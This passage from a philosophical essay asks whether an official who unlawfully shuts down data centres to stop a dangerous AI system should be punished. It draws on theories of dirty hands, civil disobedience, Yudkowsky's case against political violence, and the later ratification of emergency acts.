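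But a moral remainder is not by itself a reason to punish anyone. Walzer notes that Robert Nozick described what is left after a justified breach of a rule as a duty to make reparations, not as guilt. You owe your disappointed friend an apology, but he has no right to make you suffer. So Williams's argument supports what the official already owed, which was an explanation, an acknowledgement and payment from somebody, but punishing her as well would need a further argument.

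### De Wijze's case for punishment

Stephen de Wijze, a political theorist at Manchester, has tried to supply one. The argument of de Wijze (2012), in *Punishing ‘Dirty Hands’*, runs roughly as follows:

1. An act can be right, all things considered, and still be a serious moral wrong.
2. The person who did it, and the people who benefited, must properly acknowledge the wrong.
3. The usual reasons for punishing people don't apply, because they assume that an act is either right or wrong.
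4. Punishment can still cleanse the person who acted, recognise what the victims suffered, and mark the fact that she caused it.
5. No other response has been shown to do this adequately.
6. So the person should be punished, as well as praised.

He has defended the first step elsewhere and assumes it here, and Williams gives some reason to accept it. The second also seems right. The third is persuasive about the official in (a). Punishing her to change her behaviour would be perverse, since everyone hopes she would do the same again. She doesn't seem to deserve punishment, because she did the right thing for the right reason. A court also can't use punishment to tell her to repent, if repenting means resolving never to repeat the act.

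The disagreement is therefore mostly about what punishment can achieve for someone like her. De Wijze's idea of catharsis, or cleansing, draws on Stephen Garvey's theory that ordinary offenders atone in four stages: repentance, apology, reparation and penance. De Wijze admits that only penance easily applies to someone who acted rightly. By accepting a public burden, she can make peace with what she did and return to the community in good standing.

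This could be true of an official who can't forgive herself. But it is a weak reason for the state to punish her, because a penance she doesn't feel she needs is unlikely to cleanse her. If she does feel the need, she could resign or spend her weekends working at the hospital without a judge ordering it.

De Wijze's argument about the victims is better. It comes from the philosopher Raimond Gaita, who holds that the evil in a wrongful act reaches beyond the act and the wrongdoer's character to the person who suffers it. De Wijze thinks accepting punishment is the best way to show that one understands this. He worries about revolutionaries and politicians who believe that a right act can't also be wrong, and who have committed terrible crimes with a clear conscience. In the shutdown case, the argument has little force for the lost business but considerable force for the three patients. A country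 that gave the official a medal and dismissed the deaths as an acceptable loss would be treating the patients as if they hadn't mattered. But a public inquiry that named each of them and set out exactly how the ward lost its computers would arguably recognise them better than a prison sentence, which is much more about the official than about them.

De Wijze's last argument is that people can be responsible for harm they never meant to cause. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were, and he blinded himself when he found out. Williams's modern example is a lorry driver who causes a terrible accident. The driver will feel what Williams calls agent-regret, which a bystander won't feel, and it would be strange if he didn't. De Wijze infers that punishment can be appropriate even where blame is not.

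That conclusion goes well beyond what the example supports. Hardly anyone thinks a court should punish a careful lorry driver, even if he ought to feel awful. Oedipus's case doesn't support it either, because he punished himself. If causing harm were enough to require punishment, the state would also have to punish the technicians who carried out the official's order in good faith.

The meaning of punishment raises a further difficulty. De Wijze adopts Antony Duff's definition, on which punishment typically expresses censure, but he also allows that someone with dirty hands may not be to blame. To censure a person is to say that she is to blame, so a court that punished the official in (a) would then be telling the public something it didn't believe.

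He may avoid some of this by using "punishment" broadly. His examples range from criminal trials to losing an election, social ostracism, removal from office and resignation. He says the penalty must be proportionate and must not be cruel or violate the official's rights, and that whoever sets it should have more discretion than in an ordinary case. Many people who would never send the official to prison could accept that she should resign. But they might accept it because she exceeded her powers, not because they thought she should suffer for the deaths.

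It is also unclear whether the official has dirty hands in his sense. He says such cases arise mainly from other people's immoral projects, as when terrorists plant bombs, and he leaves natural disasters aside. A company that recklessly trained a dangerous system might count as having an immoral project. But if the company took every known precaution, its accident looks more like a natural disaster. It would be odd if the case for punishing her depended on how careful the company had been.

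### Levy's case against it

In *Punishing the dirty* (2006), Neil Levy agrees with Walzer that a person can do wrong in doing right, but argues that she should not be punished for it. As de Wijze sets out in detail, Levy first separates wrongness from blame. An excused act is wrong but not blameworthy, and someone whose malicious plan happens to turn out well may be to blame even though it did no harm. Levy then argues that a person can be blamed only if she had a way to avoid it. A person with dirty hands had none, because she would have done wrong whatever she chose. She is therefore not to blame, and since only blameworthy people deserve punishment, she doesn't deserve it. Tamar Meisels reaches the same conclusion and compares punishing such a person to punishing the innocent.

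The step about avoiding blame fits Walzer's politician well, because he is in charge and fails the people in those buildings if he lets the bombs go off. It fits the official less well. The law gave her no power to close anything, and if she had obeyed it, many people would have blamed the legislators for leaving the country unprotected. She may therefore have had a blameless option. Levy's conclusion can still hold, because it would be perverse to blame her for rejecting an option that would have let the country be destroyed. But then she is blameless because her order was right, whether or not she could have avoided blame. In (b), she overlooked a judge who could have helped, so this simpler argument isn't available and she would have to rely on her excuse.

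Levy also thinks that nobody can justify the punishment by its good effects. He argues that if effects are what count, her order was right and there is no wrong to punish. But a person can believe that the effects of a penalty matter without believing that only effects matter. Whether penalties would restrain others who might take emergency action is a separate question.

His objection to honouring and punishing someone at once is stronger. He asks what punishment could also express honour, and it is hard to think of one. Walzer concedes that citizens who punish a politician will dirty their own hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if punishing the politician is right but also wrong, somebody should punish the citizens for it, and somebody else should punish those people in turn.

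Levy wants society to confront what happened and compensate the victims in everyone's name, instead of punishing the person who acted. He says that in a democracy, the people an act was meant to benefit share responsibility for it, so punishing one person would let the others avoid theirs. This argument too applies only partly to the official, since nobody elected her or authorized her to make the decision. But the citizens did benefit, and it would be hypocritical of them to celebrate their survival while jailing the woman who secured it.

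It is less clear what confronting the events would involve, and de Wijze reasonably asks whether one would compensate Walzer's tortured prisoner with money, an apology or his freedom. Nick complains in *Do Dirty Handed Public Officials Owe Reparations* that writers on dirty hands have treated what the victims are owed as an afterthought, and both Levy and de Wijze are open to that complaint. Even so, Levy has the stronger argument about (a). He can accept that the patients were wronged, and that the official and the public owe their families a great deal, without having to explain why a blameless person should suffer for it.

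### The Daschner case

Germany has come close to doing what Walzer wanted. On 27 September 2002, Magnus Gäfgen, a law student in Frankfurt, killed the eleven-year-old son of a banking family and then demanded a million euros for the boy's return. The police watched him collect the ransom and arrested him. He told them that two other men were holding the boy in a hut by a lake.

Early on 1 October, Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy chief of the Frankfurt police, ordered an officer to threaten Gäfgen with severe pain. If the threat failed, a specially trained policeman was to inflict the pain under medical supervision. Daschner believed that the boy, if still alive, had no food and was in great danger from the cold. After about ten minutes Gäfgen revealed where the boy was, and the police found his body under a jetty. Daschner wrote a note for the file that day recording what he had ordered and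 why.

In December 2004 a Frankfurt court convicted the officer of coercion and Daschner of inciting him to commit it. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), the Frankfurt court rejected the plea of necessity because the threat had violated human dignity, which German law does not allow anyone to weigh against other interests. It cautioned both men and imposed fines that neither would have to pay unless he offended again while on probation. Daschner's fine was €10,800 (90 daily payments of €120) and the officer's was €3,600 (60 daily payments of €60).

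The judges found a great deal of mitigation, since both men had wanted only to save the boy and were exhausted and under extreme pressure, and Daschner had owned up at once. They held against him that he had first ordered the use of force the evening before, so he had not acted on impulse, and that the threats had put Gäfgen's murder conviction at risk. They concluded that the convictions alone were enough to make clear that such orders are illegal. Daschner was moved to the state interior ministry and later became head of the police headquarters for technology, logistics and administration.

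Gäfgen, by then serving a life sentence for murder, complained to the European Court of Human Rights. In June 2010 its Grand Chamber accepted that the policemen had been trying to save a child, but held that the ban on inhuman treatment has no exceptions, even in a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation. It also found that Germany had not remedied the breach. The judges called the fines "almost token" and manifestly disproportionate to a breach of such a basic right, and thought they would not deter other officials in a similar position. In the judges' view, an official convicted of ill-treatment should normally lose his job, so Daschner's later appointment gave them strong doubts about how seriously Germany had taken the offence. Finally, more than three years after Gäfgen sought legal aid to sue for compensation, the German courts had still not ruled on his claim.

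Six of the seventeen judges disagreed. According to a partly dissenting opinion, available on the legal database Lexploria, Germany had done enough by admitting the violation and by convicting and punishing the two men. The legal scholar Steven Greer later accused the court of "legal fetishism" (Strasbourg Observers, 2020). The same post reports that 183 later judgments had cited the case on ill-treatment.

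Daschner is not a clear example of someone who acted rightly. The boy was already dead, and Daschner's heads of department had repeatedly opposed the plan, proposing instead to question Gäfgen further and confront him with the boy's family. In that respect he resembles the official in (b), except that his colleagues had pointed out the lawful route to him. The case better shows how a token penalty looks to other people. Germany condemned Daschner's act and later gave him a senior post, which is roughly what punishing and honouring the same man would involve. The judges in Strasbourg thought the appointment made the punishment look insincere.

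Their ruling wouldn't settle what to do with the official in (a), because it depended on a ban without exceptions, and switching off data centres breaks no such ban. If her country belonged to the European human rights system, it would have to investigate the three deaths properly, but the ruling doesn't imply that her country would have to imprison her.

### Conviction, full punishment and dishonour

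A court could convict the official and impose little or no penalty. In (a), however, a successful plea of necessity would lead to an acquittal, and de Wijze accepts that existing criminal law does not treat any act as both justified and punishable. A legislature would have to rule out the plea, for instance by providing that no official may ever close a data centre without authority. The court could then find her guilty without sending her to prison. The rule would remain simple, and the families would have a public finding that she had wronged their relatives.

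But by convicting her, the court also declares that she should have acted differently. In (a) that is false, and the next official may believe it. She could also lose her career over the conviction. The court could give the families nearly as much by acquitting her in a judgment that plainly described what she had done to the patients. Conviction without a penalty makes more sense in (b) if her terror falls short of a full excuse, because there she should have acted differently.

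Full punishment is much harder to defend. If the judge gives her the sentence he would give someone who had shut down the same hospitals for money, he ignores that she was right. If he reduces the sentence because she was right, he needs a reason to impose any sentence at all, and de Wijze's requirement of proportionality doesn't provide one. She might ask for the full sentence, as Kaliayev did. Her request would reveal something about her character, but a judge shouldn't imprison a person who doesn't deserve it merely because she is willing.

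A country can dishonour someone without a trial. Walzer's example, in *Just and Unjust Wars*, is Arthur Harris, who led the RAF's Bomber Command from February 1942 and directed most of the bombing of German cities. After the war, the government gave other leading commanders seats in the House of Lords but did not give Harris one, though he later became a baronet. Westminster Abbey commemorated the fighter pilots who had died in the Battle of Britain, but not the bomber crews, who had died in far greater numbers. Walzer thought that Britain was quietly disowning what Harris had done for it. He found this less than admirable, because the political leaders who had approved the bombing did not share in the disgrace. But he also thought that refusing to honour Harris helped a little to reaffirm the rules that the bombing had broken.

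Harris is an awkward example of a man with dirty hands. In Walzer's view, bombing cities was defensible only while Britain was in danger of losing the war, a period that ended around the end of 1941, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Harris took command after that, so by Walzer's standard most of what he did was simply wrong. His treatment also shows how unfair dishonour can be. He never had a hearing to defend himself, and he bore the shame of a policy his superiors had approved.

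Whether the official in (a) should be dishonoured depends largely on whether dishonour means shaming her or merely declining to reward her. Shaming her would be as hypocritical as jailing her. Declining to reward her takes away nothing that was hers, because she has no right to a medal or a higher office. There is also good reason not to give her more power, since she has shown that she will set the law aside when she is sure of herself. She was right this time, but next time she may be just as sure and be wrong. A government could thank her, pay her legal costs, and appoint somebody else to run the agency.

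## Accepting the penalty in civil disobedience, and whether emergency action can borrow it

Protesters have often gone willingly to jail for acts they were sure were right. Most of them, unlike Kaliayev in Camus's play, did not think they deserved the penalty, but accepted it because of its effect on other people. Someone who took emergency action against AI might hope to win the same respect by turning herself in. The official in the shutdown case might point out that she signed her name to the order and is ready to stand trial, much as Martin Luther King was.

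### Four reasons for accepting the penalty

King wrote *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963) after police in Birmingham, Alabama, arrested him for parading without a permit. He was answering eight clergymen who had criticised his protests against segregation in the city. He admitted that it looked odd to break the law while urging the South to obey the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools. But he argued that some laws are unjust, such as those a majority imposes on a minority it has kept from voting. A person may break such a law, but must do it "openly, lovingly, and with a willingness to accept the penalty". King rejected evading or defying the law, as the fiercest segregationists did, because he thought it would lead to anarchy. In his view, someone who breaks an unjust law and accepts prison to arouse the community's conscience shows the highest respect for law.

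The American philosopher John Rawls defined civil disobedience in section 55 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971) as "a public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually aimed at changing a law or policy. The section appears with later ones in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*. His theory concerns a nearly just democracy in which some serious wrongs remain, where the protester accepts the constitution but objects to something the majority has done under it.

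King and Rawls give several reasons for accepting the penalty, which are easy to confuse. One is that it proves sincerity. Rawls thinks it is hard to convince others that one is acting from conscience, and hard even to be sure of it oneself. Someone who breaks the law openly and without violence is in effect posting a bond, because she stands to lose something if nobody believes her.

Accepting the penalty also expresses fidelity to law. The protester breaks one law but lets the legal system judge her for it. Rawls contrasts her with the militant, who may dodge the penalty because he thinks the whole system is too unjust to deserve recognition. Rawls thinks the protester can still deny that she deserves punishment and contest the charge in court, and that judges should reduce or even suspend the sentence when the protest was justifiable.

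Accepting the penalty also reassures everyone else. If people may break any law they sincerely object to, nobody knows which laws others will obey, which seems to be what King meant by anarchy. Rawls imagines a legal system that acquits anyone who breaks a law they conscientiously believe to be unjust. He thinks it might work among very honest people who trusted one another but would be unstable elsewhere. A protester who accepts the penalty shows that she isn't claiming such an exemption.

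Finally, the protester's willingness to suffer supports her appeal to the majority's sense of justice. Rawls compares civil disobedience to public speech and says it may warn and admonish but must not threaten. He holds that the final court of appeal is the electorate, not the judges or the legislature. The protester is asking voters to reconsider what they have allowed, and they may find her request harder to ignore when she is in jail.

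### Critics who reject the requirement

The historian Howard Zinn attacked the idea that protesters should accept the penalty in *Disobedience and Democracy* (1968). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* explains the objection that if an act of disobedience was morally justified, the state has no good reason to punish it, so the protester may go on to protest against her arrest, trial and sentence. This objection works well against anyone who thinks protesters deserve punishment, but less well against Rawls, who agrees that they don't and wants them to accept it for other reasons.

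The philosopher Kimberley Brownlee emphasizes communication instead. A protester may have to act in secret because the police would stop her if she announced her plans, but she can still acknowledge the act afterwards and defend it. In *Expert Report for R. v. Breen*, Brownlee (2023) also argued that deep conviction can excuse some non-violent climate activism. She took the idea from Jeremy Horder, a former law commissioner in Britain, who had applied it to conscientious objectors. Brownlee thinks it suits civil disobedients even better, because they are willing to be seen and to bear the risks of standing by their convictions. People can accept the risk of punishment without inviting it or thinking it right.

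As an excuse, this might help someone who blocked a doorway because she feared AI. It would hardly cover the official in variant (b), who overlooked a lawful route, and conviction is also a poor answer to give three bereaved families.

Candice Delmas, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry with Brownlee, thinks civil disobedience requires submitting to arrest and prosecution, but doesn't require pleading guilty or keeping quiet about the sentence. However, she thinks disobedience can be right without being civil. People who illegally shelter migrants, for example, usually have to hide what they are doing, because they couldn't continue if they announced it. Delmas calls such conduct "uncivil disobedience", a term that also covers leaks, sabotage and riots, and she thinks each kind has to be defended separately.

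William Scheuerman's main example is Edward Snowden, who copied classified files about mass surveillance by America's National Security Agency, gave them to journalists in 2013, and ended up in Russia without standing trial. Scheuerman still counts this as civil disobedience because Snowden came forward under his own name and tried to justify his actions to the public. Scheuerman also argues that it is unreasonable to expect people to accept a very long sentence.

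These critics free protesters from having to accept the penalty, but they offer little to someone who hopes that a trial will legitimise emergency action against AI. If accepting the penalty doesn't make a protest legitimate, it can't make her act legitimate either. Brownlee and Scheuerman ask instead that people admit what they did and explain why, which the official already owes to the families, whatever anyone thinks about civil disobedience.

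### Asking the public and deciding for it

When Stop AI's members chained the front door of OpenAI's headquarters, they left every important decision to the people who already held it. The company could go on building its systems, legislators could go on permitting it, and voters could ignore the protest. The official's order in the shutdown case took the data centres offline before anyone could argue with her. A pivotal act would go much further, because it would settle the matter even in countries whose governments had never heard of the person who did it.

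Because of this difference, the official's action can't serve as an appeal to the majority's sense of justice. An appeal must be made to someone who can still refuse it. The official can explain herself at her trial, and she may well persuade the jury, but the jurors can only approve or condemn what has already happened. She can also ask the legislature for better laws, but she could have done that without closing anything.

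Even the blockade does not fully fit Rawls's account of civil disobedience. He thought such disobedience should normally be confined to wrongs that anyone can see, such as denying a minority the vote. He preferred to leave disputes that depend on "theoretical and speculative beliefs", as arguments about economic policy often do, to ordinary politics. The dispute over the danger from AI is of this kind. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected on similar grounds to civil disobedience against nuclear weapons, since it depended on judgements of policy. Robert Goodin, a political theorist, replied that the line between justice and policy is flimsy, and that people may break the law to protest for the common good. Goodin seems right about the blockade, because voters who think the forecast is wrong can ignore the blockade. Many voters never accepted the forecast, and this matters far more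 for the shutdown because they could not ignore it.

By standing trial, the official shows some fidelity to law, because she respects the judges' power over her. But the trial can't undo the ten days in which she exercised authority that belonged to someone else. By contrast, a protester who sits in a doorway breaks trespass law but leaves the legislature's authority over AI intact.

Philosophers use the term "rule departure" for an official's refusal, for reasons of conscience, to do what her office requires. Such a refusal is sometimes truer to the purpose of the office than strict obedience would be. The term might describe a regulator who refused to sign a licence for a dangerous system. It describes the head of the computing agency less well, because she used a power that nobody had given her rather than declining to use one she had.

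Still, her order expired, and the people entitled to decide could then do so again. After a pivotal act, that might be impossible. If someone permanently stopped every country from building advanced AI and then turned herself in, she would be accepting a court's authority over her own liberty after overriding every government's authority over the technology.

Anyone watching a sit-in can see roughly the worst that the protesters will do. People who lived through the shutdown have learned that one official can turn off the computers their hospitals use, and they will reasonably wonder what she will do next. If she gives herself up, they know that she isn't trying to seize power, and that reassurance matters a good deal in the days after an unlawful order. They still don't know whether her successor, or a frightened engineer, will do the same thing next year.

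Proof of sincerity transfers most easily to emergency action, but it is worth the least there. A protester needs people to believe she is sincere so that they will listen. The patients' families may be sure that the official was sincere, but they want to know whether she was right and whether their relatives had to die. In variant (c), where she had no good grounds for her belief, she could be just as willing to go to prison. The penalty is also a weaker test for her than it looks, because if she thinks everyone would otherwise die, prison will seem a small sacrifice. Her willingness shows that she wasn't acting for money or out of spite, but it doesn't distinguish a careful official from a fanatic.

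### Acts that persuade and obstruct

King's civil disobedience was more coercive than Rawls's comparison with speech suggests, and a definition that ruled out coercion would exclude it. King planned the Birmingham campaign for Easter, the busiest shopping season apart from Christmas, so that a boycott would hurt the merchants. He wrote that direct action aimed to create a crisis that would "inevitably open the door to negotiation". A few years later he wrote that appeals to conscience had not been enough, and that black Americans also needed "some form of constructive coercive power".

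But the merchants could still refuse, since they might have thought keeping segregation worth the loss of their Easter trade. A sensible way to sort mixed cases is therefore to ask whether the targets can still refuse when the protest is over. After an afternoon's blockade of an office, they can. A blockade that the protesters vow to keep up until the company closes is nearer to what some critics of civil disobedience call political blackmail, though the police can usually end it within hours. If the protesters could keep it up indefinitely, they would be forcing the company to close rather than asking it to.

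Snowden is a harder case. He took the decision to keep the files secret away from officials, and nobody could make them secret again. But he also let the public take part in a larger decision, whether the surveillance should continue. Voters could not have weighed in on that before, because they did not know about the surveillance. Congress could still have kept the programmes as they were, but in 2015 it chose to end the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records.

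The official in (a) can make a similar argument, and it is probably her best one. The company training the system wasn't letting the public decide either, and if the system had escaped and done what she feared, nobody would have voted on anything again. Her order kept the question open, much as a judge may halt the demolition of an old building until both sides have been heard.

This is persuasive as long as she used the ten days to put the matter before a court or the legislature and stood aside when they decided. It is much less persuasive in (d), where nobody can establish that the system was ever going to escape, so she may have been the only person who imposed anything on anyone. It doesn't help someone who performs a pivotal act to settle the question permanently. Survivors can argue about everything else, as she might reply, but not about whether she should have been the one to choose.

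### Yudkowsky's case for leaving force to the law

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky argues that people who fear AI should not use unlawful violence. He doesn't discuss accepting the penalty, but if he is right, that question is moot for many acts.

Yudkowsky begins with a remark by the humorist P. J. O'Rourke that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head. As a boy, Yudkowsky took this to mean that government is simply violence. He now thinks a working state differs from a gang in being predictable, because its force comes from a short list of sources. If you pay your taxes, nobody shoots you. Even under dreadful rules, such as one that makes a peasant hand over two thirds of his harvest, the peasant knows how to stay out of trouble.

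This is why he wants any international ban on superhuman AI to state plainly how it would be enforced. In a 2023 article for *Time* he wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and opponents accused him of inciting terrorism. He answers that he was describing how states would enforce his proposed treaty, and that a country can only avoid force it has been clearly warned about. He would give even North Korea such a warning before any strike. In a 2026 debate with John Alioto over whether the proposal counts as lawful, the podcaster Liron Shapira argued that it has the same structure as any other proposal for international law.

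However, predictability can't be enough to make force lawful. North Korea could foresee the strike without having agreed to the treaty. If the official in the shutdown case had announced in January exactly what would make her close the data centres in June, the companies would have had what Rawls calls "fair notice", but she would still have had no authority to close them.

Yudkowsky also argues that unlawful violence would fail because the industry would replace whatever it lost. Even if Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, decided tomorrow to shut his laboratory, Google would replace him. Partial success would not help either. Closing one coal-fired power station leaves the air a little cleaner, but a superhuman AI built in Iceland would kill people in every other country too. He thinks desperation doesn't change this, just as a parent who killed a hundred puppies would not cure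 their child's cancer, however certain the diagnosis. Yudkowsky adds that violence loses a movement the sympathy of the public and of politicians, and that the people who feared nuclear war in 1945 built a coalition and eventually a system of treaties rather than attacking uranium companies.

Several readers thought Yudkowsky had overstated this. One, defending local efforts in general, argued that delay has value, because if the leading company stopped work, governments might gain months to pass laws and researchers might learn to make AI safer. Another replied that some local efforts build the alliances a treaty needs, while political violence makes those alliances harder to build. A third pointed out that "violence doesn't help at all" is a stronger claim than "violence does less good than peaceful methods", and that Yudkowsky moves towards the stronger one. The weaker claim is easier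 to defend and is enough to condemn an attack on an executive, but it has to be argued case by case, whereas the stronger claim would rule out every such act at once.

The evidence about protest movements is also thinner than the essay implies. A reader who had reviewed the research was about 90% confident that peaceful protests work and 80% confident that violent ones don't, but he had found no good evidence on movements that mix the two. Others doubted even those two conclusions, because a violent movement that wins can rewrite its own history.

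A reader from Russia questioned the argument about predictability, writing that lawmakers there draft some offences so broadly that everybody is guilty of something, which lets the state punish whomever it likes. Yudkowsky had limited his claim to states that function well, so the objection doesn't refute it. But it does mean that his argument for lawful force depends on the rule of law, not just on having a government.

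The most serious complaint was that Yudkowsky had focused on whether violence works, which shouldn't matter if it is wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who shares many of Yudkowsky's fears, condemned the attack on Altman in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* and wrote that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective". But he defends the emphasis on results, arguing that nearly everyone already agrees about the morality and fewer people see that violence would fail. When critics asked on social media whether Yudkowsky would approve of terrorism that worked, he denied having said so and linked to an old essay he wrote on why the ends don't justify the means among humans.

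Mowshowitz also collected posts by people who draw the opposite conclusion. They say that anyone who truly believed AI would kill everyone would fight, so those who condemn violence must be cowards or frauds. They treat violence as the proof of sincerity. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay noted that, according to the criminal complaint, Daniel Moreno-Gama wanted to show commitment this way. Sitting in front of a door and waiting for the police is better proof, because the protester accepts a personal loss and harms no one else.

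If Yudkowsky is right about futility, a plea of necessity for an attack on one person or company fails whether or not the attacker accepts the penalty, because the attack had no real chance of preventing extinction. The harm would be pointless even if the attacker confessed, pleaded guilty and served the full sentence.

The argument doesn't apply equally to every act. The official in (a) stopped one particular system that was about to escape, so she could succeed without stopping every other developer. A blockade can't stop AI by force, but its members may be trying to get a law passed, which Yudkowsky thinks is what people need. Even so, the movement is split over illegal protest. Goldman reports that Holly Elmore, who runs Pause AI's American organisation, expelled two men because they wanted to break the law, and that they went on to found Stop AI. At the time of the attack on Altman's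 home, Elmore was on her way to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, work she described as "democratic change through democratic means".

A pivotal act would work by definition, so the objection about futility doesn't apply to it. But it is also the kind of act for which going to jail afterwards would accomplish least. Going to jail could prove that the person who performed it was sincere, but few people would doubt that by then, and her act would have left the public almost nothing to decide except what to do with her.

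## Whether later trial and public approval can make the action legitimate

Suppose a jury acquits the official in the shutdown case, the legislature passes an act thanking her, and nine in ten voters say they want the next head of the agency to do the same. This would be good evidence that people think she decided well, but it is much less clear that their approval could retroactively give her the right to decide for them.

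### A good decision and the right to make it

In *Justification and Legitimacy*, the political philosopher Simmons (1999) distinguishes a state's justification from its legitimacy. A state is justified if it is morally acceptable and better than having no state. It is legitimate if it has a right to impose duties on particular people and make them comply. Following John Locke, Simmons thinks a state can get that right only from its actual dealings with those people, normally from their free consent. He compares a state to a business, which can be efficient, generous and good to its willing customers without having any right to bill you for a service you never ordered.

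The official may have saved 50 million people, but Simmons points out that we don't usually think unsolicited benefits give anyone a right to direct the people who receive them. Everyone would have had excellent reasons to consent if she had asked, but that doesn't give her the right either, because they did not actually consent.

Simmons contrasts this view with one he finds in Kant and many later philosophers, that the argument that justifies the state also makes it legitimate. Kant thought that nobody's rights are secure without a state, and that a neighbour who stays outside the law injures me simply by making me insecure. A company training a system it can't control arguably does the same to everybody. But Kant concluded that people must submit to a common authority. An official acting without legal power isn't such an authority, so Kant's argument supports a law governing AI companies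 much better than it supports her order.

Even a follower of Locke can accept that she didn't need a right to rule the company whose system was about to escape, since anyone may resist a threat to their own life. But the hospitals and the other businesses weren't threatening anyone, and she lacked the authority she needed over them.

Thorburn (2008), in *Justifications, Powers, and Authority*, finds a similar gap in criminal law. An officer who searches a house without a required warrant is not justified, even if a magistrate would certainly have granted one. A prison officer who punishes a man before the court has sentenced him is a vigilante, even if the court later orders the same punishment. The decision may have been a good one in both cases, but someone else had the authority to make it. Thorburn concludes that a legal justification always involves a decision by a person who had the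 power to make it.

Thorburn gives ordinary citizens this power only as a stopgap, treating someone who destroys property to prevent a greater evil as a temporary public official of the lowest rank, who may decide only when she can't reach anyone higher. This gives the official in variant (a) a better claim than Simmons's view does, because no lawful route remained and the decision fell to her. In (b) she could have gone to a judge, so the decision wasn't hers to make, however sincerely she made it. Even in (a), Thorburn's account fits her case imperfectly, because it gives citizens narrower powers than a police constable's, and closing every large data centre in a country is a broad power.

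On this account, a trial can't give the official authority. The judges can only review whether she had the power to decide and used it reasonably, given what she knew at the time. If they acquit her, they find that she had the right to act all along.

Gardner (2010), in *Justification under Authority*, accepts part of this. He agrees that courts leave some of the judgement to a police officer making an arrest, but denies that they do so for people acting in self-defence. The official is probably more like the self-defender, because no law gave her discretion over data centres. A court that followed Gardner would decide for itself whether the shutdown was justified, without special deference to her opinion.

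### Gross's extra-legal measures model

Oren Gross, a law professor then at the University of Minnesota, thought that the public could settle the matter afterwards. He was writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, about wars, rebellions and terrorism, and he expressly set aside natural disasters and economic crises. According to Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, democracies usually handle such crises badly. Some insist that the ordinary law applies unchanged, which he considers naive or hypocritical, because governments break it anyway. Others stretch the law to cover whatever they think necessary, and the stretched rules tend to stay in place when the crisis is over. He would prefer officials to break the law openly, as follows:

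1. An official faces an extreme danger that she can't meet lawfully, and she breaks the law for the public good. The law stays as it was, with no exception written into it.
2. She tells the public fully what she did and admits that it was illegal.
3. The public decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to ratify what she did. Until it does, she is exposed to dismissal, lawsuits and prosecution.

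Ratification can take many forms. A legislature may pass an act of indemnity, which protects officials from lawsuits and prosecution. Voters may re-elect a leader who has confessed, a prosecutor may decline to bring charges, a jury may acquit in defiance of the law, or a president may grant a pardon. Gross thinks most of these would spare the official without making her act legal, though a legislature could go further and change the law. The victims might still get compensation.

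Gross borrows the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's distinction between the "obvious question" of what to do and the "tragic question" of whether any option is free from serious wrongdoing. An official can answer the obvious question correctly and still have dirty hands in Walzer's sense. Gross adds a procedure for deciding what should happen to her. He also wants citizens to face the tragic question themselves, so that nobody can later claim not to have known what officials did in their name.

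In *Models of extra-legality*, Gross and Ní Aoláin (2009) distinguish the model from the view of political realists, who also think that governments must sometimes act outside the law. A realist may treat the law as irrelevant in an emergency, but Gross thinks it still applies, so an official who breaks it must answer for doing so.

Long before Gross, Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* that rulers have a "prerogative" to act for the public good without the law's direction, "and sometimes even against it". One of his examples is pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire. As Gross reads him, Locke assumed that people tacitly agree in advance to any use of this power that benefits them, so the ruler need not ask them again. If a ruler abuses the power, the people have no judge on earth to turn to and can only revolt. Gross considers this too trusting and wants explicit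 approval of each particular act afterwards.

He found something closer to that in *Thomas Jefferson to John B. Colvin* (1810). Jefferson wrote that senior officials must sometimes assume powers the law doesn't give them, because saving the country is a higher duty than obeying its written laws. He imagined that in the autumn of 1805, three weeks before Congress was due to meet, the president could have bought the Floridas for a good price. The president should have waited, since Congress would probably have approved the purchase in time. But if he had foreseen that one obstructive congressman would drag out the debate until the seller changed his mind, he should have bought them and trusted Congress to forgive him. By this test, the official must have good reason to think that the system will escape before her legislature can act, not just that the legislature is slow. She has such a reason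 in (a).

Jefferson allowed this only to people in high office, on great occasions, and not to those with "petty duties". The head of a national agency might qualify, but a systems engineer would not. He also expected the officer to act "at his own peril". In an earlier letter about the Louisiana Purchase, which Gross quotes, Jefferson compared himself to a guardian who makes a good but unauthorised bargain for a child. When the child comes of age, the guardian must say, "I pretend to no right to bind you: you may disavow me". Jefferson did not always follow his own advice, since he admitted only in private that he thought the purchase unconstitutional. He was also not neutral in 1810, because part of his letter defended arrests that one of his generals had made in New Orleans.

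### Officials who asked for approval

Gross's main example is George Little, captain of the USS *Boston*. During an undeclared naval war with France, Congress let the president order the seizure of ships sailing to French ports, but President Adams's order also covered ships sailing from them. Little obeyed the order and captured the *Flying Fish*, which was flying the Danish flag and had left a French port. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court made him pay damages, because a president's instructions cannot legalise what Congress has not allowed. Chief Justice Marshall admitted that he had first wanted to let Little off. In January 1807, Congress reimbursed Little for the damages, interest and charges.

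Little's case fits the model less well than Gross suggests. He was following his president's orders and had not knowingly broken the law to save the country, so he had no such act to confess. Congress paid what an obedient officer owed, which is much easier than approving an official's private decision to set the law aside.

Andrew Jackson is a closer parallel to the official. As the general in New Orleans in early 1815, he ignored a court order to release a prisoner and then locked up the judge who had issued it. He was fined $1,000 for contempt, and President Madison refused to ratify what he had done. Congress repaid the fine with interest 29 years later, after Jackson had become famous and served two terms as president, though the facts about New Orleans had not changed.

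Abraham Lincoln's request was closer to what Gross has in mind. The American Civil War began in April 1861, while Congress was not sitting. Lincoln enlarged the army and navy, blockaded southern ports and let his generals hold suspects without trial. On 4 July he told Congress that he had taken these measures, "whether strictly legal or not", in response to popular demand and public necessity, and that he trusted it to ratify them. On 6 August, Congress ratified his actions concerning the armed forces and the militia. In 1863 it passed a broader law that gave officials immunity.

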